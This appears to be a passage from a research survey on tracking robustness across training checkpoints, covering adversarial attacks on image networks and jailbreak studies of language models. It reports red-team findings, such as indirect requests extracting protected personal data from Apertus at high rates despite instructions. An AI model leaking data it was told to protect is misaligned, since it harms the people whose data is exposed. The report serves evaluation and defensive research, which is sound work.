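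The benefit of softening labels depends on the training method and the attack. Softening every label by the same amount, with a similar average, gave only 51.99%. When Lee and colleagues added difficulty-based softening to two stronger training methods, each gained about half a point. On SVHN, it seemed to raise robust accuracy under PGD by almost 24 points, from 52.88% to 76.53%, but the gain under A³ was about seven points, from 35.20% to 42.01%. A developer who tested the remedy with PGD alone would therefore greatly overestimate its benefit. Lee and colleagues compare this result to gradient masking.

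Soft labels can also cause robust overfitting, the problem they are meant to solve. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) links robust overfitting to overconfident labels from the teacher network, and reduces it by giving training images different weights. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

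Researchers still normally choose checkpoints by robust accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) does this with a ten-step PGD test after every epoch. In its comparison of faster training methods, multi-step PGD training with weight averaging still scores best, but it takes several times as much compute.

### Noise inside the network

Adversarial training usually makes a network's answers steadier under noise added to the image, as the PRBench results showed. *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021) found that it makes them less steady under noise that arises inside the network.

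They studied an analogue chip that stores each of the network's weights as the electrical conductance of a memory device. The inputs arrive as voltages. Each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and a shared wire adds up the currents, so the chip computes a weighted sum in one step. Unwanted resistance in the wires and devices makes the sums slightly wrong, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

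Tao and colleagues simulated two such chips, one built from small grids of devices and one from larger, less precise grids. They ran four network designs on them, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training at four budgets. On ordinary pictures with no attack, accuracy fell by these amounts compared with exact digital hardware:

| Simulated chip | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
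|---|---|---|
| Small grids | 3.4 points | 6.2 points |
| Large grids | 6.4 points | 10.3 points |

In the worst case, an adversarially trained network lost 20 points.

Tao and colleagues call this tolerance of internal errors "noise stability" too, but it is a different property from steadiness under input noise. Suppose a network multiplies a signal by a in one layer and by b in the next. Input noise is multiplied by a · b, while an error that arises between the layers is multiplied only by b. If training halves a and doubles b, the network's answers and its response to input noise stay the same, but the internal error has twice the effect.

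After adversarial training, the errors in most of the later layers of the real networks were larger relative to the signal. Tao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training tends to find parameters where small changes raise the loss sharply, so the chip's errors do more harm. They compared only finished networks, so we don't know when in training this sensitivity develops.

The chip's errors raised robust accuracy by 5 to 10 points against PGD attacks computed for the exact digital network, but only when the attack's budget was larger than the one used in training. This gain relies on the attacker not knowing about the hardware. Earlier work on networks with ordinary training found that giving the attacker access to the chip removed much of the benefit, so the higher score is partly due to the attack being computed for a different network.

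## When does robustness rise late in ordinary training?

Adversarial robustness fell during fine-tuning and late in adversarial training, but in ordinary training it can rise long after test accuracy has settled. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) call this delayed robustness. It depends on how the network is built and trained, and part of their most striking result may be due to the attack failing.

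### Thousands of passes after accuracy

Humayun and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and attacked it with PGD as training went on. The network began to resist the attack after about 10,000 updates. By 200,000 updates, its robust accuracy nearly matched its ordinary accuracy.

The paper's title refers to grokking, in which a network fits its training data and only much later starts to do well on new data. Researchers first saw this in small networks learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In delayed robustness, test accuracy can rise at the usual time while robust accuracy rises late.

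The delay can be very long. In another experiment, a small network trained on only 1,000 MNIST digits in batches of 200 began to resist attacks after about 10,000 updates, or 2,000 passes through the data. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, ran a similar experiment and also saw robustness rise late. Humayun and colleagues report the same pattern on CIFAR-100, on Imagenette (ten easy classes from ImageNet), and in a small GPT, a text-generating network trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare.

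### Counting the folds near a picture

Humayun and colleagues explain the late rise through the network's geometry. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. The network's response has a fold wherever a neuron's total crosses zero. Between folds, the whole network behaves like a linear model.

Local complexity is the number of folds close to a given input. They estimate it as follows:

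1. Pick 25 random directions at right angles to each other, and move the input by 0.005 both ways along each. This gives 50 nearby points.
2. Pass all 50 points through the network.
3. At each neuron, check whether the total is positive for some points and negative for others. If so, the neuron's fold runs through the neighbourhood.
4. Count these neurons over all the layers.

If a neuron's total is x − 0.5, where x is a single input, its fold is at x = 0.5. For an input of 0.503, the nearby points 0.498 and 0.508 lie on either side of the fold, so the neuron is counted. It isn't counted for an input of 0.6, because the nearby points 0.595 and 0.605 are both above the fold.

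Local complexity typically fell at the start of training, rose while the network was fitting its training data, and then fell again. The second fall came before robustness began to rise. During this fall, the folds moved away from the data and gathered around the decision boundary, a process called region migration. In a two-dimensional slice through one MNIST network's input space, two areas near the boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 linear regions, while two areas of the same size further away contained about 33,000 each.

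Having few folds near the data isn't enough to make a network robust, though. A linear classifier has no folds, yet the one that averaged 10,000 weak features lost nearly all its accuracy under attack. Folds are also counted only very close to the data. An attack that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.03 moves the picture a straight-line distance of 1.66, over 300 times the distance from the data to the points used to count folds.

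Patel and Montúfar partly explain why robustness can rise as the density of folds falls. They prove that a low density limits the average size of the network's gradient, although the limit also depends on how strongly the later layers amplify signals. In an MNIST network whose initial parameters were twice the usual size, the density and the gradient both fell late in training, and robustness rose. With initial parameters of the usual size, robustness still rose as the density fell, but the gradient didn't always shrink, so smaller gradients can't be the whole explanation.

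### What brings the rise forward or prevents it

Humayun and colleagues changed one feature of training at a time:

| Change | Data | Effect on the late rise |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | MNIST | Earlier |
| Width from 20 to 2,000 neurons | MNIST | Earlier |
| Training set from 1,000 to 60,000 digits | MNIST | Earlier |
| The same increase, with random labels | MNIST | Later |
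| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | MNIST | Later |
| Batch normalisation added | CIFAR-10 | Absent or much later |

Weight decay steadily pulls the parameters toward zero during training. Its effect is less clear than the table suggests, because the paper reports elsewhere that weight decay can speed up or delay region migration, depending on the amount.

Batch normalisation matters most in practice, because so many image networks use it. It subtracts the batch average from each neuron's total, which places the neuron's fold in the middle of the data and makes it hard for the fold to move away. In a ResNet18 trained with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet, local complexity kept rising and the folds showed no sign of migrating.

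They leave open why the folds move away so late. Earlier work gives one reason a network might keep changing after it has fitted its training data. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied the margin, the smallest lead of the right class's score over the other classes' scores on any training example. A network can increase this lead without changing any answers just by making its parameters larger, so they divide the margin by a measure of the parameters' size. For a broad class of networks, they prove that this normalised margin tends to grow once the training loss is low enough.

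A larger normalised margin should push the decision boundary away from the training examples, unless the network also becomes more sensitive to its input. To test this, Lyu and Li trained an MNIST network for 10,000 passes, raising the learning rate as the loss fell. Between passes 38 and 10,000, the training loss fell from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸⁸², and the normalised margin grew 21-fold. Test accuracy fell from 99.3% to 99.1%, but robust accuracy on test pictures rose for attacks with a straight-line (L2) length above about 0.2. Most of the gain came in the first 935 passes. The margin grew much more slowly with a constant learning rate, so a developer using ordinary settings might have to train for a very long time to get the same benefit.

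A network's outputs may also become steadier under noise late in training. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (Tan and Huang, 2023) measured how far Gaussian noise with σ = 0.04 moved a network's outputs on its training examples. In an MNIST network and in one learning modular addition, the outputs moved less after training accuracy had reached 100%. This measure differs from noise stability, which depends on how often noise flips the predicted label. That rate can stay the same even as the outputs become steadier. Studies of delayed robustness would need to record noise stability at the same checkpoints as adversarial robustness to show whether the two scores rise together.

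### A few very large signals

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the finding with AutoAttack and proposed a cause for region migration. Activations are the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. In many language models, a handful become hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, and these are called massive activations. The researchers found them in image networks too, with values of about 15,000 in a ResNet18.

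Their argument depends on how far a layer's input x is from a neuron's fold. If the neuron has weights w and a constant b, then

distance = |w · x + b| / (length of w)

Suppose the constant is zero and the weights have a length of 1, with 0.6 on one signal and a combined length of 0.8 on the others. If that signal is 5 and the others have a combined length of 5, the signal contributes 3 to the total and the others contribute between -4 and 4. These contributions can cancel, so the input may lie on the fold. If the signal grows to 100 while the others stay the same, it contributes 60 and the others can cancel at most 4 of that, so the input is at least 56 away from the fold.

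Fahradyan and colleagues prove a version of this for a whole network, provided every neuron gives the large signal enough weight. The proof covers simple networks with residual connections, which carry signals past each layer, but not the attention or normalisation layers in the transformers they tested. It also starts from a point where the large signal already exists, so it doesn't cover what an attack does in earlier layers.

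Removing the residual connections from an MNIST network made the large activations fade from layer to layer. But delayed robustness also occurred in the simple MNIST and convolutional networks of Humayun and colleagues, which had no residual connections. Large activations that persist through the network may therefore be one cause of delayed robustness, but they probably aren't necessary for it.

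To test cause and effect, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations to zero in trained models and compared this with zeroing the same number at random. ViT Tiny is a small vision transformer, and Pythia 160M is a language model with 160 million parameters. Consistency here is adversarial consistency, the share of all predictions that survive the attack:

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
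|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| | Largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | Largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
| | Largest 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
| | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

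Zeroing the largest activations moved the folds back towards the data and made predictions much easier to change. In the GPT, consistency fell from 59.38% to 1.95%, while zeroing random activations lowered it by only two points. But accuracy also fell, from 63.48% to 25.98%, and a damaged model may be easier to attack whatever caused the damage. The random control matches the number of activations removed but not the damage. A fairer test would disrupt other activations until accuracy fell equally far, then compare consistency.

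Fahradyan and colleagues also followed Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They attacked the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text inside the model, not the words themselves. In the version with 1.4 billion parameters, the large activations grew as local complexity fell and robust accuracy rose. These changes came earlier in training than in the smaller experiments, a difference the researchers tentatively attribute to Pythia's much larger dataset. An earlier rise in robust accuracy is harder to separate from the ordinary growth in accuracy, because robust accuracy is accuracy times conditional robustness.

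The robustness may also be small. Robust accuracy can't exceed adversarial consistency, so the trained Pythia 160M in the table had a robust accuracy of at most 6.64%.

### Could the attack have been failing?

Gradient masking could explain much of the 2024 result on CIFAR-10. The ResNet18 was trained for a very long time without weight decay, which tends to make a network extremely confident and its loss gradient extremely small. PGD then barely works, and robust accuracy is almost equal to ordinary accuracy, as it was here.

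The size of the effect is suspicious too. Humayun and colleagues used a smallest budget of 0.03, which is nearly 8/255 if colour values ran from 0 to 1. At 8/255, the ordinary ResNet18 in PRBench had no robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and even PGD training reached only 46.34%. It would be remarkable if longer ordinary training alone could almost close the gap between robust and ordinary accuracy.

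Patel and Montúfar point out that small gradients make it harder for attacks such as PGD to find damaging changes, and offer this as a reason why such networks may be robust. But gradient masking works the same way, so the attacks may be missing damaging changes that exist.

Masking is a less likely explanation for the MNIST results. Fahradyan and colleagues trained their MNIST networks with squared error, following the 2024 set-up. This loss pushes the right class's score towards 1 and the others towards 0, so training doesn't keep widening the gap between them. Lyu and Li used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which compares raw scores and so doesn't rely on the gradient of the usual loss, which can vanish.

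Tests with AutoAttack give further evidence that some of the rise is real. Fahradyan and colleagues found a late rise in robustness to AutoAttack in several kinds of network. They write that the 2024 study used only PGD, but that study's appendix also shows robustness to AutoAttack increasing in one experiment.

But these tests don't confirm the 2024 figures for CIFAR-10. The budget for the ResNet18 and the vision transformers was 0.0025 (about 0.6/255), a twelfth of the smallest budget in the earlier study. A network can resist changes that small and still fail at 0.03. The attacks also took only ten steps, and the GPT and Pythia tests left out the gradient-free Square Attack. Running full AutoAttack on the 2024 ResNet18 at a budget of 0.03 would show how much of its robustness was real.

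### Why does robustness rise in some runs and fall in others?

The table sets the main rising and falling cases side by side, with budgets as the largest change to each value unless stated otherwise:

| Study and data | Starting point | Length of training | Normalisation | Attack and budget | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pejo, CIFAR-10 | From scratch | 10 federated rounds | Batch | PGD, 0.3 | Falls |
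| Li and colleagues, Caltech-256 | Pretrained | Peak near update 400 | Layer | PGD, 0.004 | Rises, then falls |
| Humayun and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | From scratch | 200,000 updates | None | PGD, 0.03 or more | Rises late |
| Fahradyan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 (ViT Tiny) | From scratch | Long after accuracy settles | Layer | AutoAttack, 0.0025 | Rises late |
| Lyu and Li, MNIST | From scratch | 10,000 passes | None | Carlini–Wagner, length above 0.2 | Rises late |

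Normalisation is the only one of these differences that has been tested directly. Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to otherwise identical networks, and the late rise disappeared or came much later. This could help explain why Pejo, whose network used batch normalisation, saw no recovery. But it doesn't explain why robustness fell, and the high score after the first round may not have reflected real robustness.

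Normalisation can't explain the decline in fine-tuning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer that uses layer normalisation, which rescales signals within each input instead of across a batch. Fahradyan and colleagues kept layer normalisation in their transformers and still saw robustness rise late.

The budget doesn't explain the difference between these two studies either, since both used 1/255 or less, yet robustness fell in one and rose in the other. They did use different attacks, but as a model grows more confident, masking usually makes PGD scores too high, so masking is unlikely to have caused the fall in fine-tuning. The budget matters more for Pejo, whose attack was so large that a late rise in true robustness would have been very hard to achieve.

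Length of training is a plausible explanation, but still conjecture. Robustness peaked near update 400 in fine-tuning, whereas the ResNet18 only began to resist attacks after about 10,000 updates. A fine-tuned model might recover if trained for long enough. Long training isn't enough by itself, though, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that robustness fell severely when they kept training after the loss had reached its minimum.

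The effect of the starting point is also untested. A pretrained network may already have its folds far from the data and a few very large activations, and fine-tuning could disturb both. If so, local complexity should rise as robustness falls after update 400. Measuring local complexity at Li and colleagues' checkpoints would test this. Continuing the same runs to 200,000 updates would show whether robustness eventually recovers.

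## Do language models show the same disagreements?

Robustness scores for language models also diverge, both during training and between releases. But no study published in 2026 seems to have measured both stability under rewording and resistance to attack on the same series of checkpoints. The evidence is therefore less direct than for images, and much of it compares two kinds of attack, or accuracy with consistency.

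### Noise and attack in text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, so researchers can't add Gaussian noise to a sentence. Instead, they test everyday variations such as typos, odd spacing and paraphrases. They also run the same prompt several times, because a model may answer differently each time. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of such variations, reports that typos and spacing changes lower accuracy by several points even in the largest models tested.

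An attack is usually a prompt, often called a jailbreak, built to make the model do something its developer trained it to refuse. The attacks on Pythia's internal lists of numbers were an exception. The standard score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, so lower is better. A model that refuses every request scores 0%, much as the model that always answers "cat" is perfectly stable.

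A paraphrase test usually measures whether the model still solves an ordinary task, while a jailbreak test usually measures whether it gives a harmful answer. The two tests also have no common limit on how much the prompt can change. For both reasons, the rule that a worst-case score can't exceed an average-case score doesn't apply.

The attack success rate also depends heavily on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three models. One kind of attack had an average success rate of 96.0% when they searched the answers for keywords, but 2.7% when another language model judged the answers.

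The number of attempts matters too, because a model whose answers vary from run to run can be much easier to attack than its single-attempt score indicates. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer in 3% of single attempts. The first has a 3% chance of failing each time, whatever the prompt, while the second always fails on three prompts in 100 and never on the others. If an attacker tries each prompt 20 times, the first model fails at least once on about 46% of the prompts (1 − 0.97²⁰), and the second still fails on only 3%.

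### One model through training

Developers first pretrain a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then post-train it, typically in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example conversations. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), it is rewarded for good answers. The order of the last two varies.

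In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined 360 pretraining checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model. To test robustness, they changed the case of 5% of the letters in each sentence, then trained a simple classifier to tell altered sentences from originals using the model's internal signals. The classifier's accuracy rose early in pretraining and fluctuated afterwards.

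This score measures whether typos show up in the model's signals, which is almost the opposite of noise stability. If typos had no effect on a model's signals, they would never change its answers, and the classifier could only guess. So the early rise doesn't show that the model's answers became steadier.

Post-training has clearer effects. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares twelve checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained one branch to answer directly (Instruct) and another to reason first (Think). The table gives the share of unsafe answers on two safety tests:

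| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT brought nearly all the improvement. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and RL lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. The Instruct branch finished with twice as many unsafe answers on AILuminate as it had after SFT. Each stage used different data and a different objective, so we can't tell from these figures whether the data or the objective caused the change.

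SFT has a mixed effect on robustness to noise. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that base models failed to write coherent answers when a prompt was split into unusual tokens without changing its text. Post-trained models coped much better, mostly because of SFT. However, *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on instructions raises average performance but leaves sensitivity to wording largely intact. SFT may therefore make a model far more likely to refuse harmful requests without making its answers much steadier under paraphrase. Testing this would require measuring both scores on the same checkpoints.

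### Two attacks, opposite trends

Even two attack scores can disagree during post-training. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested Apertus, an open Swiss model, after each stage. The model had access to invented personal records and was instructed not to reveal other people's data. Some requests for the data were direct and others were indirect.

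In the 70-billion-parameter version, DPO cut the success rate of direct requests from 32% to 4%. Indirect requests succeeded 84% of the time after SFT, 96% after RL, which came before DPO in this model, and 95% in the released model. A developer who tested only direct requests would have seen a large gain in confidentiality, although the data remained almost as easy to extract as ever.

In the 8-billion-parameter version, the success rate of indirect requests rose from 71% after SFT to 82% after RL and 97% after DPO, while the rate for direct requests stayed fairly stable. A final stage, meant to align the model with its developers' written principles, changed little. When the model reasoned before answering, its reasoning or its answer exposed protected data in 87% to 91% of replies at every stage.

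The training data may explain this. The RL stage rewarded answers that an automatic checker accepted, on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and none of its 349,300 prompts were about safety. In the smaller model, DPO favoured the answers that a judge rated most helpful. Both stages could make a model more likely to supply information. But Otroshi Shahreza didn't retrain the model with different data, so this is a guess. RL of this kind doesn't always weaken safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that it improved reasoning while preserving safeguards.

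### When one habit moves two scores

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) followed four models with up to 7 billion parameters through training on human preferences. It scored each model before and after SFT, and again after either DPO or PPO, an older method that uses reinforcement learning. All the training data came from a general collection of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

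The scores moved in different directions. On average, the models failed to recognise 56.8% of immoral actions before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. Toxicity hardly changed. Agreement with stereotypes rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by 25%, and leaks of private information rose by 12%. SFT caused most of the changes in stereotyping and truthfulness, while PPO and DPO caused most of the extra leaks.

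The improvement in ethics and the rise in stereotyping may both come partly from a greater tendency to answer "yes". The ethics test consisted of 983 questions about whether an immoral action was against human morality, so the right answer was always "yes". The stereotype test consisted of 1,152 questions about whether the model agreed with a biased statement, so the right answer was never "yes". A model that learned to answer "yes" to every question would get a perfect score on the first test and the worst possible score on the second, without learning anything about morality or stereotypes.

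Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that preference training made the models more inclined to agree with users, but they use this to explain only the stereotyping. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show how much of the improvement came from that tendency.

### Small changes to the weights

A model can also be sensitive to changes in its weights. This matters because developers routinely change the weights after pretraining, by fine-tuning them or rounding them to save memory.

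Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can both improve a model and make it more fragile. They pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, then added Gaussian noise to the weights. They measured the damage by the rise in perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

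The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Suppose perplexity falls from 30 to 25 to 23 over three training lengths, and noise adds 1, 3 and 8 to those values. The noisy models then have perplexities of 31, 28 and 31. The model keeps improving, but its noisy copy improves and then gets worse, which is the U-shaped curve that Springer and colleagues found.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect. They fine-tuned public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though it had been better before fine-tuning. They saw no such decline in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

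Differences in sensitivity between the public checkpoints could come from the learning rate as well as from training length. The checkpoints came from a single run whose learning rate changed over time, and *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that rounding the weights does less harm to models trained with larger learning rates. Springer and colleagues dealt with this in their small models by lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run, so those experiments are better evidence that longer training itself increases sensitivity.

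In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how a small change to a model's weights affects it as training continues. They made two copies of a checkpoint, changed the weights of one by a nominal 10⁻⁵, and trained both on identical data for 1,000 more steps. The model had 77 million parameters, and a full run took 5,000 steps.

Copies made at step 2,000 ended up disagreeing on the most likely next token about 27% of the time, while copies made at step 4,000 disagreed only 1% to 1.5% of the time. In both cases, the two copies' average losses differed by at most 0.06, so the loss curve showed almost no sign of the disagreement.

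Accuracy can also stay the same when a model's answers change. On 200 questions from a test of physical common sense, the change at step 2,000 altered 28 answers but left accuracy at 56.0%. Each question has two possible answers, so 14 answers must have gone from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right.

In all three of Liu and colleagues' small-model runs, the most sensitive checkpoint came earlier than the least sensitive one. They measured sensitivity by how far two copies of a model drift apart. Two copies can give quite different answers while being equally good, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Springer and colleagues, who measured how much worse a model gets when its weights change. The drift was also much smaller in OLMo-1B, where the copies disagreed on about 2.3% of next tokens.

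### Do newer models behave more consistently?

Comparing released models doesn't isolate the effect of more training, because the models can also differ in size, data and design. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models worked as agents, using tools to complete tasks in several steps. The GAIA benchmark had 165 research tasks, and τ-bench had 26 customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times and also worked from five paraphrases of the instructions.

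Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it consistently. Most of the newest models handled paraphrases well on τ-bench, but the same kind of rewording caused marked drops for several models on GAIA.

Part of the gap between accuracy and consistency may come from the consistency formula. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then

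outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts at a task scores 1 on it. Four successes give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because its results are just as consistent.

Suppose an agent has the same chance of success on every task. As that chance rises from 10% to 50%, the agent's consistency over many attempts falls from 0.64 to 0, then returns to 0.64 when the chance reaches 90%. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but this consistency measure depends on it.

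The formula may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their behaviour vary more. Smaller models may also be consistent because they fail the same tasks every time. Reporting consistency only for tasks that an agent solves at least once would help separate the two explanations.

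The paraphrase score has a different weakness because it compares only overall accuracy. It divides accuracy on the paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. If rewording makes an agent fail 20 tasks it used to solve and solve 20 it used to fail, the score is still 1, whereas noise stability would count all 40 changes.

Rabanser and colleagues didn't test adversarial attacks, so their results can't show whether resistance to attack followed the same trend. Other comparisons show that this resistance doesn't always improve with newer releases. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports combined success rates for two kinds of attack, counting an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judges found the answer harmful. The rate was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

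An update can also make a model more resistant to one kind of attack and less resistant to others. *Robustness Over Time* (2023), which compares successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen models, reports that a later version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better but was more prone to misclassification and hallucination (making things up).

### How much is luck?

Differences of a few points between two models may be due to chance in training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 models of a billion parameters each. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets. The three models trained on each dataset differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They then gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different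 order each time.

Researchers collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared which prompts worked on which models. The results for two models from the same pretraining run were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, for models trained on different data. The most effective of 91 attack types was the same for a model and its counterpart from another run on the same data in only 27% of cases.

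Overall success rates also varied. A single model's rate typically differed by about 3.4 points from the average for models trained on the same data. When Chang and colleagues used one model from each of two datasets to judge which dataset produced safer models, they ranked the datasets in the wrong order 23% of the time.

Chance matters less when researchers compare checkpoints from one run, because they share the same pretraining. By the same team's figures, varying only the order of the safety-training examples would change a model's success rate by roughly two points. The changes in Apertus, from 71% to 97% for one attack and from 32% to 4% for another, are far larger. The 5.5-point difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret. Small models with high failure rates may vary more than large ones with low rates, and nobody outside Anthropic can retrain either Fable model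 to measure how much its rate varies.

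## How should robustness be tracked from checkpoint to checkpoint?

Checkpoints from one run differ less by chance than separately trained models do, so a developer can detect much smaller changes between checkpoints. This holds only if the test stays the same and the scores measure what the developer thinks they measure.

### Keep the inputs and the recipe fixed

The developer should choose the test inputs before training starts, keep them out of the training data, and use the same ones at every checkpoint. The noise added to each input should also be saved and reused, so that any change in the answers must come from a change in the model.

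The attacked pictures have to be computed afresh for every checkpoint, with the same budget, step size, number of steps and number of restarts. A picture altered to fool the model at update 400 exploits the weaknesses the model has at that point. The model at update 4,000 may resist that picture only because its weaknesses are different, just as the simulated analogue chips partly resisted attacks computed for a different network.

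The report should include all these settings and the scale of the inputs, since a budget of 0.3 means little without that scale. Pejo expects even a different kind of noise or a different attack to change the clients' scores in "subtle but meaningful" ways.

### Save every answer

For each input, the program should save the true label and the model's label on the original, noisy and attacked versions. This takes a few kilobytes per checkpoint for 1,000 inputs, and the developer can calculate every score from it later. Accuracy, noise stability, conditional robustness and robust accuracy belong side by side, with a count of how often the model predicted each class. Any one of them can mislead without the others:

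| Pattern across checkpoints | Possible cause | What to look at next |
|---|---|---|
| Both robustness scores start near 1 and fall, while accuracy starts near chance | The early model gave most inputs the same label | Count of each predicted class |
| Noise stability holds while conditional robustness falls | The decision boundary moved closer, or the model now relies on more of the input values | Stronger noise and smaller attack budgets |
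| Conditional robustness falls while robust accuracy stays level | New right answers are fragile, or old ones have weakened | Inputs that both checkpoints classify correctly |
| Robust accuracy jumps late in ordinary training | The attack has stopped working | A stronger attack |

### Use several budgets

Testing at a single attack budget can miss a real change in robustness. If a model already scores zero, as CLIP did at 4/255, its score can't fall any further, and a noise score of 99.9% can barely rise. Testing at several budgets, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, makes it likely that at least one score can move in both directions. The developer can also estimate the budget at which half of the model's correct answers stay correct. If that budget falls from 2/255 to 1/255, the model has become easier to attack, even if its score at 8/255 was always zero.

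Testing five budgets needn't take five times as much compute as testing one. A change that fools the model within 1/255 is also allowed at 2/255, so only the inputs that survive the smaller budget need another attack. Similarly, if a surprising rise in robustness is re-tested with AutoAttack, the attack only has to run on the inputs that survived PGD, which might be 300 out of 1,000. The earlier checkpoint needs the same re-test, because comparing its PGD score with the later checkpoint's AutoAttack score would create a false fall in robustness.

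### Test often while the model is changing fast

Li and colleagues argue that testing once per epoch is too infrequent for fine-tuning, because a model may learn its task within a few epochs. By testing every 50 updates, they found an early peak in robustness that less frequent tests could have missed. They tested accuracy on unfamiliar picture styles less often, at first every 200 updates, because those tests took more computation.

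Frequent attacks take a lot of computation. Fifteen attack steps on 1,000 pictures require 15,000 gradient calculations, while fifty training updates with 128 pictures each require 6,400. Testing after every 50 updates would therefore more than triple the computation for that stretch of training.

A developer can save compute by storing many checkpoints and testing only some of them at first. If robustness drops between two tested checkpoints, the developer can go back and test the ones in between. This would have helped in Li's runs between updates 700 and 3,000, where testing every 1,000 updates gives only two or three points for measuring how quickly robustness fell.

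The first measurement should come before any training. Pejo left the first round out of the clients' contribution scores because the change from an untrained model would have outweighed later changes. Leaving it out makes sense for dividing credit, but most of the change in robustness may happen in that round.

### How big does a difference have to be?

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If the true score is p and the test has n inputs, the typical error, called the standard error, is

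standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.3 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.21 / 1,000), or about 0.014. If two checkpoints are tested on separate sets of 1,000 inputs, both scores have this error, so the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, or about 0.020. At the usual 95% confidence level, the scores must differ by about twice that, or 0.04, before we can tell them apart.

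| Inputs in each test | Standard error at a score of 0.3 | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.013 |

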